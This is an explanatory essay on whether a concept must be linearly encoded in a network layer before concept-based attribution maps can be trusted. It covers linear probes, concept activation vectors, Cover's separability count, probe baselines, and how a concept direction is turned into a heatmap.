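# Whether a concept must be linearly encoded in a layer before concept-based attribution maps can be trusted

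## Concepts, probes and concept maps

In explainable AI, concept-based attribution maps are heatmaps that show where in an image a classifier detects a concept, meaning a visual property that people have a name for, such as stripes. Some also estimate how much the concept adds to the classifier's prediction. Most rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to one direction in the activations of a neural network layer, which are the numbers the layer computes from the image. This raises the questions of whether a map can be trusted at all when that assumption fails, and whether it should be trusted just because a test supports the assumption.

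The field's stock example is a classifier that labels a photograph "zebra" with high confidence. We would like to know whether it detected the stripes, and whether it found them on the animal or elsewhere, such as in the shadows on the grass. "Striped" is not one of the classes the network learned to predict, so no output shows this directly and we have to look inside the network.

### Activations and the split of a network

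Most of this research studies convolutional neural networks, which classify a picture by passing it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers a layer produces for a picture are its activations. In a convolutional layer, they form a stack of grids, called feature maps or channels. Each grid roughly keeps the layout of the picture, so a number near its upper left depends mostly on the upper left of the picture. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines layers of ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last of which have 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 cells, or 100,352 numbers per picture.

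Choosing a layer *l* splits the network in two. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) writes the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the image x to the activations of layer *l*, and h maps those activations to one score per class. Whether the layer carries information about stripes depends only on g, but whether the "zebra" score uses that information also depends on h.

### The probe and the concept activation vector

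*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to look for a concept in a layer, which defines the concept by examples. For stripes, an analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough. Passing both sets through g gives two clouds of points in a space with one dimension for each number in the layer.

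The analyst then trains a linear classifier, the probe, to tell the two clouds apart. Training changes the probe's own weights but not the network under study, which is why Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compared probes to thermometers. For activations *a*, the probe computes the score *v* · *a* + *b*, where *v* is a list of weights, one per activation, and *b* is a constant. It classifies the activations as "striped" if the score is positive and "not striped" if it is negative. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and *v* is its normal, a vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call *v* the concept activation vector, or CAV. A step along *v* raises the probe's score more than an equally long step in any other direction.

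A linear probe measures whether a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not just whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion printed next to its raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, a later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, yet in ResNet-50 the error of probes for the network's own classes fell from 94% at the earliest block they tested to 31% at the last. The error fell because the later blocks put the information into a form that a linear probe could use.

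Some methods compute the CAV without training, by subtracting the average activations of pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) does this, as does *ConEx* (2026), a more recent method for making concept maps. With or without training, a single direction represents the concept.

Kim and colleagues used CAVs to compute the TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score. For each picture of a class, the method checks whether moving the activations a tiny step along the CAV would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures for which it would. A score near 1 for stripes and zebras means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score of almost every zebra picture.

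The procedure always returns a direction. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures, used in place of the striped ones, produces a CAV, though a meaningless one. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and discard the concept if its TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a network, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

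### Saliency maps and attribution

A TCAV score describes a whole class and gives no location within an image. An ordinary saliency map marks the pixels that mattered for one prediction on one image, but it doesn't show which feature of those pixels mattered. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a highlighted patch on a golf ball could mean that the network recognised the round shape, the dimples or something else.

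People are poor at working out from a saliency map which concept a network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a caption written into them, and used accuracy on caption-free pictures to work out whether each network relied more on the image or on the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the image and the caption each were to the network. People correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered only two saliency methods and three classes, so it does not show that saliency maps fail in general, but it does explain why people want maps tied to a named concept.

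Heatmap techniques divide the credit for a score among the parts of the input. The score can be a class score or a probe's score for a concept, so the same technique can be used to attribute either the classification or the probe's detection of the concept to parts of the input.

The simplest technique uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a given picture a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as the weights. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

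Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to find which regions of a picture mattered to a classifier. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If the probability of the correct class dropped, the covered region mattered. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The method is easy to understand but requires many runs of the network. A picture with a grey square in it is also unlike the training data, so part of a drop may occur because the picture is unusual.

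Integrated gradients repair a fault in the plain gradient, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network of one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although x alone produced the rise. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

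IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, i indexes the inputs, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, the full rise. This illustrates completeness, the property that the credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Completeness holds even if the baseline is poorly chosen, and a different baseline would give different credits. De Santis and colleagues apply the method to the activations of a layer instead of the pixels, which lets them weight the credits by a CAV.

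### Three things a map can be right about

A CAV and a way of assigning credit can be used to make two kinds of explanation. A concept map shows where in the image the layer's activations point towards the concept, whatever class the network predicts. A concept attribution estimates how much the concept contributes to the score of a given class, as a number or a map. De Santis and colleagues compute both. *Why Fake?* (2026), which examines detectors of faked images, also presents maps of a concept's presence alongside maps of its contribution to the prediction.

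The question of whether a map is right can mean three things. A map is faithful to the probe if the regions it highlights are the ones that drive the probe's score. The direction behind the map is aligned with the concept if it responds to stripes rather than to savannah grass or other things that tend to accompany stripes. If the direction is not aligned, the map can find the stripes only by luck. An explanation is faithful to the classifier if it correctly shows what drives the model's own prediction, here the "zebra" score.

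A concept map can be faithful to its probe even when the probe's direction does not match the intended concept. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that classifies photographs of celebrities by gender with 98.6% accuracy. Lucieri and colleagues trained probes for facial attributes on one of its layers, and the probes for facial hair all exceeded 80% accuracy. They then moved a black patch over each face and recorded the probe's score. The resulting maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards and never sideburns. Because the patches tested the probe's own score, there is little reason to doubt that the maps were faithful to the probe, so the mismatch was in the probe's direction. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned facial hair in general, because distinguishing between styles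 would not help it separate men from women. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it measured the probe's score and not the gender score. The photographs also had no outlines marking the sideburns, so the maps could only be judged by eye.

A heatmap of a feature can locate a concept correctly but explain the classifier's prediction poorly. Zeiler and Fergus tested a picture containing several objects. The strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer picked out human faces, but the classifier's output depended on a dog.

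*GCAV* (2025) reports that when Visual-TCAV mapped "striped" on a zebra, merging the maps from all layers into one, the result spread beyond the animal to parts of the sky and surroundings. We can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the directions had picked up features of the savannah along with the stripes, or whether the directions were accurate and the conversion into a heatmap was imprecise.

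### The precondition argument and its converse

The case for demanding linear encoding before anyone trusts a map is short:

1. A concept map comes from a direction in a layer's activations, and shows where the activations point along it.
2. The direction stands for the concept only if it separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it.
3. If a linear probe fails on pictures it was not trained on, the analyst has no such direction for that layer.
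4. So a failed probe voids the map.

The argument originates with Kim and colleagues, although their method made no maps. They define the CAV as the normal of a boundary that separates the examples, which is premise 2 in geometric form. They also used probe accuracy on held-out pictures to estimate in which layers a network learns a concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the now current reading, that the network has "not sufficiently learned" a concept if the probe separates the examples poorly. They credit this to Kim and colleagues, who had more carefully called probe accuracy a lower bound, which allows for a concept that the layer encodes but a linear probe cannot detect. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) distinguishes between a probe that fails because the network never learned the concept and one that fails because the layer encodes it non-linearly. A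 map drawn from the failed direction is void in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the network detects stripes.

Premise 2 also oversimplifies by treating separation as all or nothing. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy of these probes at 80 to 95%, and the argument includes no threshold below which a probe counts as having failed.

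A successful probe does not guarantee a sound concept map, because the premises establish only that separation is necessary for a meaningful direction, not that it is sufficient. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say it is widely assumed that an accurate probe yields a CAV faithful to its concept, and they list Kim and colleagues among many who use accuracy as a mark of quality. Kim and colleagues did not rely on accuracy alone, however. To see what a CAV had captured, they also sorted pictures by their similarity to it and generated images that activate it strongly. De Santis and colleagues instead offer the concept map as a visual check on whether the CAV represents the intended concept. Using the probe to validate the map and the map to validate the probe is circular, so one of them still needs checking against something independent, such as a hand-drawn outline of the stripes.

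The sideburns probe is accurate but picks out beards, so it is a counterexample to the converse for alignment. The converse also fails for faithfulness to the classifier, because a probe uses only the activations that g produces and does not depend on h. Replacing everything after the layer with a classifier that does not use stripes would leave the probe, its accuracy and the concept map unchanged.

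## What it means for a layer to encode a concept linearly

The precondition argument depends on a direction that "separates" pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Researchers use that word, and the phrase "linearly encoded", for three different claims about a layer:

1. Some hyperplane splits the training examples, with every picture that has the concept on one side and every picture that lacks it on the other.
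2. One linear function of the activations predicts the concept on new pictures, not just on the ones used to fit it.
3. Adding the concept to a picture, with everything else unchanged, moves the activations by roughly the same vector whatever the picture.

The claims broadly increase in strength. The first holds for almost any concept in a large layer, including made-up ones. The second is the usual meaning of "linearly encoded", and the third is what people mean by "the direction for stripes".

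A linear probe can predict a concept perfectly even if the concept does not shift a layer's activations by a constant vector. Suppose a layer has only two activations. A plain cup produces (0, 0) and a striped cup (0, 1), while a plain curtain produces (4, 0) and a striped curtain (7, 1). The second activation predicts stripes perfectly, but stripes move the cup by (0, 1) and the curtain by (3, 1). The shift can also be constant while a probe predicts poorly. If stripes always add 1 to an activation that already varies by 10 with the brightness of the picture, a probe that reads this activation will often be wrong.

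*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the third claim. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the shift always has the same direction but its length may vary. Under additive linearity, its length is also constant.

### Why a clean split of the training examples means little

A counting formula that several mathematicians found independently shows that the first claim is weak. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof of the formula and explained its implications for machines that learn to classify. There are 2^N ways to give each of N points in a d-dimensional space one of two labels. The formula counts how many of these labellings a hyperplane can reproduce, with one label on each side.

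Cover's basic version covers hyperplanes through the origin. A probe also has a constant *b*, which lets its hyperplane sit anywhere, and this has the same effect as one extra dimension. For such hyperplanes the count, which *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives as an upper limit for any set of points, is

L(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The points reach this limit if they are in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line.

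Orhan (2014) derives the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane reproduces a labelling of the first N points, the new point falls on one side of it or the other, so at least one label for the new point is always possible. Both labels are possible exactly when some hyperplane that reproduces the labelling can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that allow it is L(N, d−1). This gives L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and repeating the step produces the sum.

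With four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label. With three points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all the possible labellings. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can split up to d + 1 points in general position under every possible labelling. This is because a probe has d weights and a constant, and adjusting these d + 1 numbers is enough to give the points any scores we like.

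Beyond that number, the share of labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce declines slowly at first. It is still exactly one half at 2(d + 1) points, so Cover put the classifier's capacity at two patterns per adjustable weight.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "building", "dog" and "car", using 50 pictures that contained each concept and 50 that did not. The training pictures were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts. But the layer produces 100,352 activations per picture, about a thousand times the number of pictures. If the pictures are in general position, a hyperplane can separate them under any of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings, including one chosen by coin toss. The training set would need more than 100,353 pictures before any labelling became impossible to separate, and 200,706 before half did. Averaging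 each channel over its 49 cells, a common way to shrink the data, would still leave 2,048 numbers per picture, far more than the 100 pictures.

One objection is that the activations of real pictures may occupy only a small part of the space, in which case general position can fail. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's count to such data and showed that fewer labellings are then separable. Their result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A curved two-dimensional sheet can bend through many more dimensions, which allows a hyperplane to separate more labellings. If the 100 pictures all lay in a flat subspace of 20 dimensions, a hyperplane could reproduce fewer than one in a billion of their labellings, and a perfect split would be strong evidence. If their activations are linearly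 independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every labelling remains separable however the full population of pictures is arranged. The objection is therefore right in principle, but it would support the first claim only for layers whose activations lie in far fewer dimensions than anyone has shown for this one.

Perfect splits are also common in language models. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 cases (six datasets at 28 layers each). A perfect split may also have existed in the other 16 cases, because the fitting procedure sometimes stopped before converging.

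### Held-out accuracy and what to compare it with

Cover also worked out when a set of training points determines the label of a new one. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both fit the training data but put the point on opposite sides. With no more training points than dimensions, and all points in general position, every new point is ambiguous. In the ResNet-50 case this means that, for any new picture, one probe that fits the training data perfectly would label it "dog" and another would label it "no dog". For randomly labelled points in a space of many dimensions, the chance of ambiguity falls to one in ten only at about eleven training points per dimension, or 1.1 million pictures for this layer.

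Yet probes trained on 100 pictures do work on new ones. The probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues averaged 81% accuracy on new pictures, where guessing would give 50%. This is possible because points of the same category tend to bunch together and training procedures tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the categories. Cover's calculation left out both factors. The counting argument therefore guarantees only the probe's result on its training pictures, and its accuracy on new ones has to come from some regularity in how the layer arranges the pictures.

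When several probes separate the training data perfectly, the concept vector depends on which one is chosen. If the data are separable and nothing penalises large weights, the weights of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, grow without limit during training, and only their direction is meaningful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that plain stochastic gradient descent moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whereas Adam, another common training method, arrives at noticeably different weights. Two analysts using the same pictures and the same layer can therefore obtain different CAVs, both with no training errors.

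Held-out accuracy needs a comparison before it means anything. With 100 test pictures of each kind, as in this experiment, a guessing probe would get about 100 of 200 right, give or take 7. A score of 81% is 162 right, far outside that range, but a score of 55% could easily be luck. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfection 1:

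a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing. On this scale 81% on a two-way choice becomes 0.62. The rescaling also allows a fair comparison with a five-way choice, where guessing gives only 20%. Accuracy is misleading when the concept is rare: if only 1% of the test pictures contain stripes, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

A random-label baseline measures how well a probe can score without any concept to learn. The analyst assigns the labels at random, trains the same kind of probe on them and compares its scores with the real probe's. In a layer like the one in ResNet-50, the random-label probe would match the real one on the training pictures but drop to about 50% on new ones. The gap between the two probes on new pictures is the part of the result that depends on the concept's labels.

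A permutation test turns the comparison into a probability. The analyst shuffles the real labels, which keeps the numbers of positive and negative examples fixed, then retrains the probe and records its held-out accuracy. After many shuffles, such as 999, the analyst counts how often the shuffled labels did at least as well as the real ones. If they never did, labels unrelated to the pictures would produce such a result about once in 1,000 tries. The test assumes that the pictures are independent. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, violate this assumption if they are split between the training and test sets, because the probe can then succeed by recognising a scene.

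It also helps to run the probe on an untrained copy of the network. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes probes that estimated the distance to each part of an indoor scene from the activations of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Even when the network had random weights, the probes did better than a constant guess, probably because the network's input includes each patch's position and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer things than the top. Training the network reduced the error by a further 23%, and only that reduction reflects something the network learned.

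These comparisons rule out chance, and the last one also rules out regularities that any network of the same design would pass on. None of them can distinguish stripes from other features that tend to appear with them.

### Which layers meet the second claim

Linear probes for the classes that a network learned to predict usually become more accurate with depth. Alain and Bengio saw this in ResNet-50, and later work has found the same. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in the larger ResNet152, the accuracy of probes for 300 classes rose almost steadily from layer to layer and peaked only at the end. We should expect this rise because the last step of a classifier is a linear function, and training pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable for that step.

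The exceptions come from transformers. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and an efficient vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and fitted linear probes to several layers throughout training. ResNet-50 behaved as expected. In the transformer, probes on every block improved at first, but those on the early blocks then got worse while those on the later blocks kept improving. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks and in a version trained on a second dataset. A layer can therefore lose linear separability during training while the network as a whole improves. This doesn't contradict the rule that later layers separate classes better, because the decline was over training time, not depth. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that it may be related to how transformers learn to combine nearby and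 distant parts of a picture, but they did not test this.

Unlike with classes, nothing in training directly rewards a network for making a concept separable in its last layer or any other. Textures are the closest case to stripes. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) probes several networks for texture categories at an early, a middle and a deep layer. Most networks scored best at the deep layer, but iGPT, which was trained to generate images instead of classifying them, scored best at the middle one. *From Edges to Depth* shows a similar pattern for distance in a single classifier. Probes read distance best at layers 5 to 8 of the vision transformer, and by the last layer they had lost much of their advantage over the untrained network. Recognizing a chair does not require its distance, so the final layers may well discard that information or store it in a less accessible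 form.

Theodoridis and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on individual concepts. They studied small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was on the road. They tested their probes on a town that had not appeared in training. For objects within 20 metres, probes for presence performed at chance in the first layers and almost perfectly by the middle or late layers of the part that processes the picture. Probes for the direction in which a pedestrian was walking did poorly throughout the models when given activations averaged over the whole picture. People can easily see both concepts, so we can't use how obvious a concept looks to judge whether a layer will encode it linearly.

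The probes for presence and for the number of pedestrians also usually worked well on real street photographs, although they were trained only on simulated images. This is a stronger result than accuracy on held-out images from the same simulator.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Concept-based explanations seem to assume that concepts are simpler than the class they explain. If we explain "bedroom" by "bed", we imagine that the network detects the bed first and infers the bedroom from it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether commonly used concepts are in fact easier to detect than classes. They trained linear probes for the concepts on the features of ResNet18, a small network in the same family as ResNet-50. They scored the probes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks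 pictures with the concept above pictures without it. The score is adjusted for how often the concept occurs, so that rare concepts can be compared with common ones.

The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a standard collection of labelled objects, parts and textures, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. In a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" with the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

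The comparison favours the classes somewhat, because their scores came from networks trained to predict them, while the concept probes used features that a network had learned for another task. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried features from a network trained on the scenes and found no significant difference, which weakens this objection for Broden. A low score for bathtubs shows that a linear probe on those features ranks them poorly, though the network may still detect them. But a map drawn from a linear probe requires the probe to rank the concept well, and many concepts in a standard collection barely met this requirement. Newer and larger networks may do better, and the result is best read as a warning against assuming that a concept is linearly encoded because it has a simple name.

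In a second experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on two different collections of photographs. The vectors classified photographs from their own collection reasonably well. Yet the two vectors for a concept were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that this was due to differences between the collections, such as dogs being far more common in one than in the other. The second claim held within each collection, but there was no sign of a single direction for the concept across both.

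### One direction or several

Sonthalia and colleagues tested the third claim on a much larger scale. They used 46 vision encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector) and ten kinds of change, including "two" to "three", "clean" to "dirty", "dog" to "horse" and "young" to "old". For each change, they collected pictures from several visual settings. The number three, for example, appeared as a handwritten digit, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

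Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, so Sonthalia and colleagues matched each picture of a two with a picture of a three from the same setting. They chose the pairs to minimize the total distance between the matched vectors. Each pair gives a displacement, the vector from the two to the three. They left out one pair at a time, averaged the displacements of the rest, and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the left-out pair's displacement. The mean of these similarities is the direction consistency. To compare settings, they measured the similarity between the average displacement in one setting, such as fingers, and the displacements in another, such as digits. They used displacements between randomly chosen pictures as a baseline.

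The consistency was significantly above the baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a setting, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests between settings. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. For example, a network can have one direction for "three" in digits and an unrelated one for "three" in fingers.

The 99.1% is evidence that directions exist within settings, but it doesn't show that they are precise. For a vision transformer trained to classify, the consistency for "two" to "three" in handwritten digits was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees between a typical displacement and the average one. The displacements therefore tend toward a shared direction but are not a constant vector. Part of the scatter must come from the matching, since a handwritten two and the three it is matched with also differ in slant and thickness, so the true consistency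 may be higher. SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, reached 0.86 for fingers, or about 31 degrees.

How well a direction transfers between settings depends on the concept. The direction from "dog" to "horse" passed 99.3% of the tests and "young" to "old" passed 94.6%, but "two" to "three" passed 46.9% and "dry" to "wet" 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a horse has the same shape in a photograph and in a sketch, and old skin is wrinkled on both a face and a hand, whereas three dots and the digit 3 have nothing visible in common.

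The result also depends on the network. For "clean" to "dirty", the transformer trained to classify failed the test in 11 of 12 pairings of settings, while CLIP, another model trained on pictures with captions, failed in only one. Across the 46 encoders, those with more consistent directions within settings also had more consistent directions between settings, for all ten kinds of change. This matters for concept maps because the networks people want to explain are often plain classifiers. A CAV for "dirty" learned from photographs of rooms may give a meaningless map of a dirty carpet, even if its held-out accuracy on rooms is excellent.

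Where a direction did carry over, it could serve as a probe in the new setting, and these probes were more accurate when the consistency between settings was higher. Sonthalia and colleagues re-estimated the midpoint between the two groups in each setting, using five pictures per group, so the experiment doesn't show that the same threshold would work across settings. They also examined only each encoder's final vector. CAVs often come from earlier layers, where the fragmentation could be more or less severe.

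### Why a network might need constant directions

There is a theoretical reason to expect the third claim to hold in a sufficiently good network. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what the activations must look like for linear probes to recognise familiar concepts in combinations that never occurred in training, such as a person sitting on a cat.

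Their setting is idealised. A picture has k concepts, each either present or absent, which makes 2^k combinations. The network is fixed, and someone trains linear probes on its output by gradient descent with the usual loss function, using only some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues impose three conditions:

- The probes can represent every combination of concepts.
- Probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the other combinations correctly too.
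- Retraining on a different permitted set leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

They prove that the activations must then be additively linear, meaning they are a sum with one term per concept, z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k, where each term depends only on whether its own concept is present. The change one concept makes must also be orthogonal (perpendicular) to the change any other concept makes. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data tends towards the boundary with the widest gap. If retraining on other combinations of concepts must never change the predictions, every training point has to lie at the same distance from that boundary. Switching one concept on or off then shifts the activations by a fixed amount.

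Orthogonality connects the third claim to the second. In the earlier example, stripes added a constant amount to an activation that brightness changed much more, and the probe failed. If the two shifts are perpendicular, changing the brightness does not change the score along the stripes direction. That score takes only two values, one for striped pictures and one for plain ones, so a probe can separate them without error. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that in the same setting additive and orthogonal activations are enough for this kind of generalisation.

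Existing networks only partly meet the conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family, a sum of one term per concept explained 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the activations, compared with 12 to 42% for the random baseline. The changes made by different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, so training brings them closer to perpendicular. Networks whose activations fit the sum better also did better on unseen combinations of concepts.

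The theorem describes an ideal case. Its third condition requires a probe to give exactly the same probabilities after retraining on different pictures, which no real probe does, and Uselis and colleagues say that a version with approximate stability remains to be worked out. The theorem therefore can't be used to argue that a given network must have a constant direction for stripes. Its practical use is in showing that if the shift for stripes differs between cups and curtains, then in this idealised setting some choice of training pictures will produce a probe that either fails on other combinations or changes its predictions.

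### What the statement should assert

"The concept is linearly encoded in layer *l*" should mean that a single linear function of that layer's activations predicts the concept on new pictures clearly better than the same procedure would with arbitrary labels. The claim is incomplete until the analyst specifies which pictures and activations it refers to.

The choice of pictures matters because a direction can identify a concept in pictures of rooms but not in pictures of carpets. The choice of negative examples matters too, because a probe that separates striped things from random photographs may not separate them from dotted things.

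Analysts often compress a layer's activations before training a probe on them, which can affect whether the probe succeeds. Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes to tell which of a truck's two indicator lights was on. When they averaged the activations over the whole picture, the probes stayed near chance in the part of the model that processes the picture. When they instead averaged the left and right halves of the same layer's activations separately and kept both, probes on the best model reached about 85% on the chance-corrected scale for trucks 5 metres away. Averaging over the whole picture had removed the information about left and right, so a failed probe on averaged activations is weak evidence that the layer itself doesn't linearly encode the concept.

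Linear encoding is a matter of degree. In the driving experiments, the presence of a pedestrian was almost perfectly readable at short range and became less readable with distance, but the encoding didn't stop at any particular point. Statistical significance doesn't provide a cut-off either, because it depends on the number of test pictures. With 10,000 pictures, an accuracy of 51% would be distinguishable from guessing, though a probe that weak would be useless for nearly any purpose. The average ResNet-50 probe, at 81%, passes every test against chance but still misjudges about one picture in five. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how the map will be used.

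## How a concept direction is turned into a map

Every method for making a concept map starts from a direction *v* and the activations of one image. The methods differ in how they map these numbers to locations in the image. Some of their steps work only if the concept is linearly encoded, while others would work with any kind of probe.

### Tracing the probe's score back to the pixels

The most direct approach treats the probe as an extra output of the network and applies an ordinary saliency method to it. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, did this for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (400 in their case) and reconstructs the picture from them. Such a network has no class scores to explain, so they defined a concept score. Their direction for "smiling" is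 a difference of means, the average list for smiling faces minus the average for the others. The score S of a picture x is the dot product of this direction with the picture's own list g(x), and the map is the gradient of the score:

S = *v* · g(x)

map at pixel j = ∂S/∂xⱼ

The first formula relies on linearity, because it assumes that a weighted sum of the activations measures the concept. The second doesn't, because a gradient with respect to the pixels can be computed for any smooth function, including the score of a non-linear probe.

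A concept can be linearly encoded and still be missing from its map, because the tracing step can fail even when the direction works. Brocki and Chung added artificial squares to some of the face pictures, blue in one test and black in another. In both tests the concept score clearly separated the pictures with a square from those without, but the gradient map highlighted the blue square and missed the black one. They attribute the miss to the gradient calculation, since the scores were fine. A likely reason is that a black pixel has the value zero, and the rules Brocki and Chung used for passing gradients backwards can block units whose value is zero.

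Lucieri and colleagues used both gradients and occlusion. For the gradient version, they kept roughly the 10% of activations with the largest weights in *v*, computed gradients for 15 noisy copies of the picture, and averaged the squared gradients. Averaging over noisy copies makes the map less speckled, but squaring removes the sign, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Their formula also differentiates the retained activations rather than the probe's score, so the weights determine which activations count, but not whether they count for or against the concept.

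The occlusion version moves a black patch of 30 by 30 pixels across the picture in steps of 10. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, this takes 400 runs of the network. In the paper's tests, occlusion located concepts better than gradients did. It needs only a score, so it depends on linearity only through the probe. However, placing a black patch over a black square leaves the picture unchanged, so the score doesn't change either.

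### Choosing the direction by averages

Convolutional layers keep the rough layout of the picture, so a map can be made without tracing the concept back to the pixels, which takes less computation. Visual-TCAV (De Santis and colleagues) multiplies each feature map by a weight and adds the results. The weights again come from a difference of means, here between pictures of the concept and 500 random pictures. The study used 30 pictures for each concept collected with a search engine and 120 for each texture from a standard collection.

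Taking the difference of means is the first step of Visual-TCAV that relies on linearity, and it assumes a stronger form of linearity than a probe does. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the difference of means is the best fit to a model in which the concept adds the same vector to every picture's activations and everything else is noise. If the concept shifts different pictures differently, the method returns the average shift, which may not separate pictures with the concept from those without it.

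The cups and curtains in the previous section are an example of this. The striped cup (0, 1) and striped curtain (7, 1) average (3.5, 1), and the plain cup (0, 0) and plain curtain (4, 0) average (2, 0), so the difference of means is (1.5, 1). Along this direction, the plain curtain scores 6 and the striped cup scores 1. A map made from the difference of means would therefore highlight the plain curtain more strongly than the striped cup, even though the second activation alone predicts stripes perfectly and the concept is linearly encoded in the usual sense.

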